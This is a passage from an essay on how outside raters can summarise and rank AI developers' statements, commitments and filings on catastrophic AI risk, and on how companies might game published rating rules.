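A rater can prevent some of this by writing the short version. For Anthropic, it could be: "Anthropic warns that advanced AI could threaten humanity, considers severe hidden misalignment in its current models very unlikely, and has delayed its next model. Its chief executive puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, but the company has published no figure of its own." This takes about fifteen seconds to read and keeps the claims separate, as a weather forecast does with the temperature and the chance of rain.

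A single grade is simpler only because the rater has already decided how many alarming remarks make up for a missing commitment, and readers who disagree can't undo that decision. When people need a ranking, for example to choose an employer or an investment, the rater can publish one for each layer. The legislator would probably care most about the ranking by commitments.

The other objection is that companies can game any published rule. If raters count formal documents, a company can add a sentence about extinction to its framework. If they count essays, the chief executive can write one, and if they prefer recent texts, the company can reissue an old page with a new date. Developers already have some control over which texts count, since Anthropic and OpenAI each chose which document California would enforce, and neither chose its best-known framework.

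The objection that developers could write texts just to improve their scores is strongest for assertions and beliefs, because a company can easily sound worried. It is weaker for commitments, because outsiders can hold a developer to a promise, such as not using a model internally until it has passed a specific test, even if the developer made it just to improve its score. Gaming the scores is also harder when raters use more than one rule, since the company would have to change its framework, its filings and its leaders' remarks together.

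Keeping the rule secret would make it even harder to game, but then nobody could check whether the rater had applied it consistently. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and its rules for collecting it, so outsiders can see where its staff departed from those rules.
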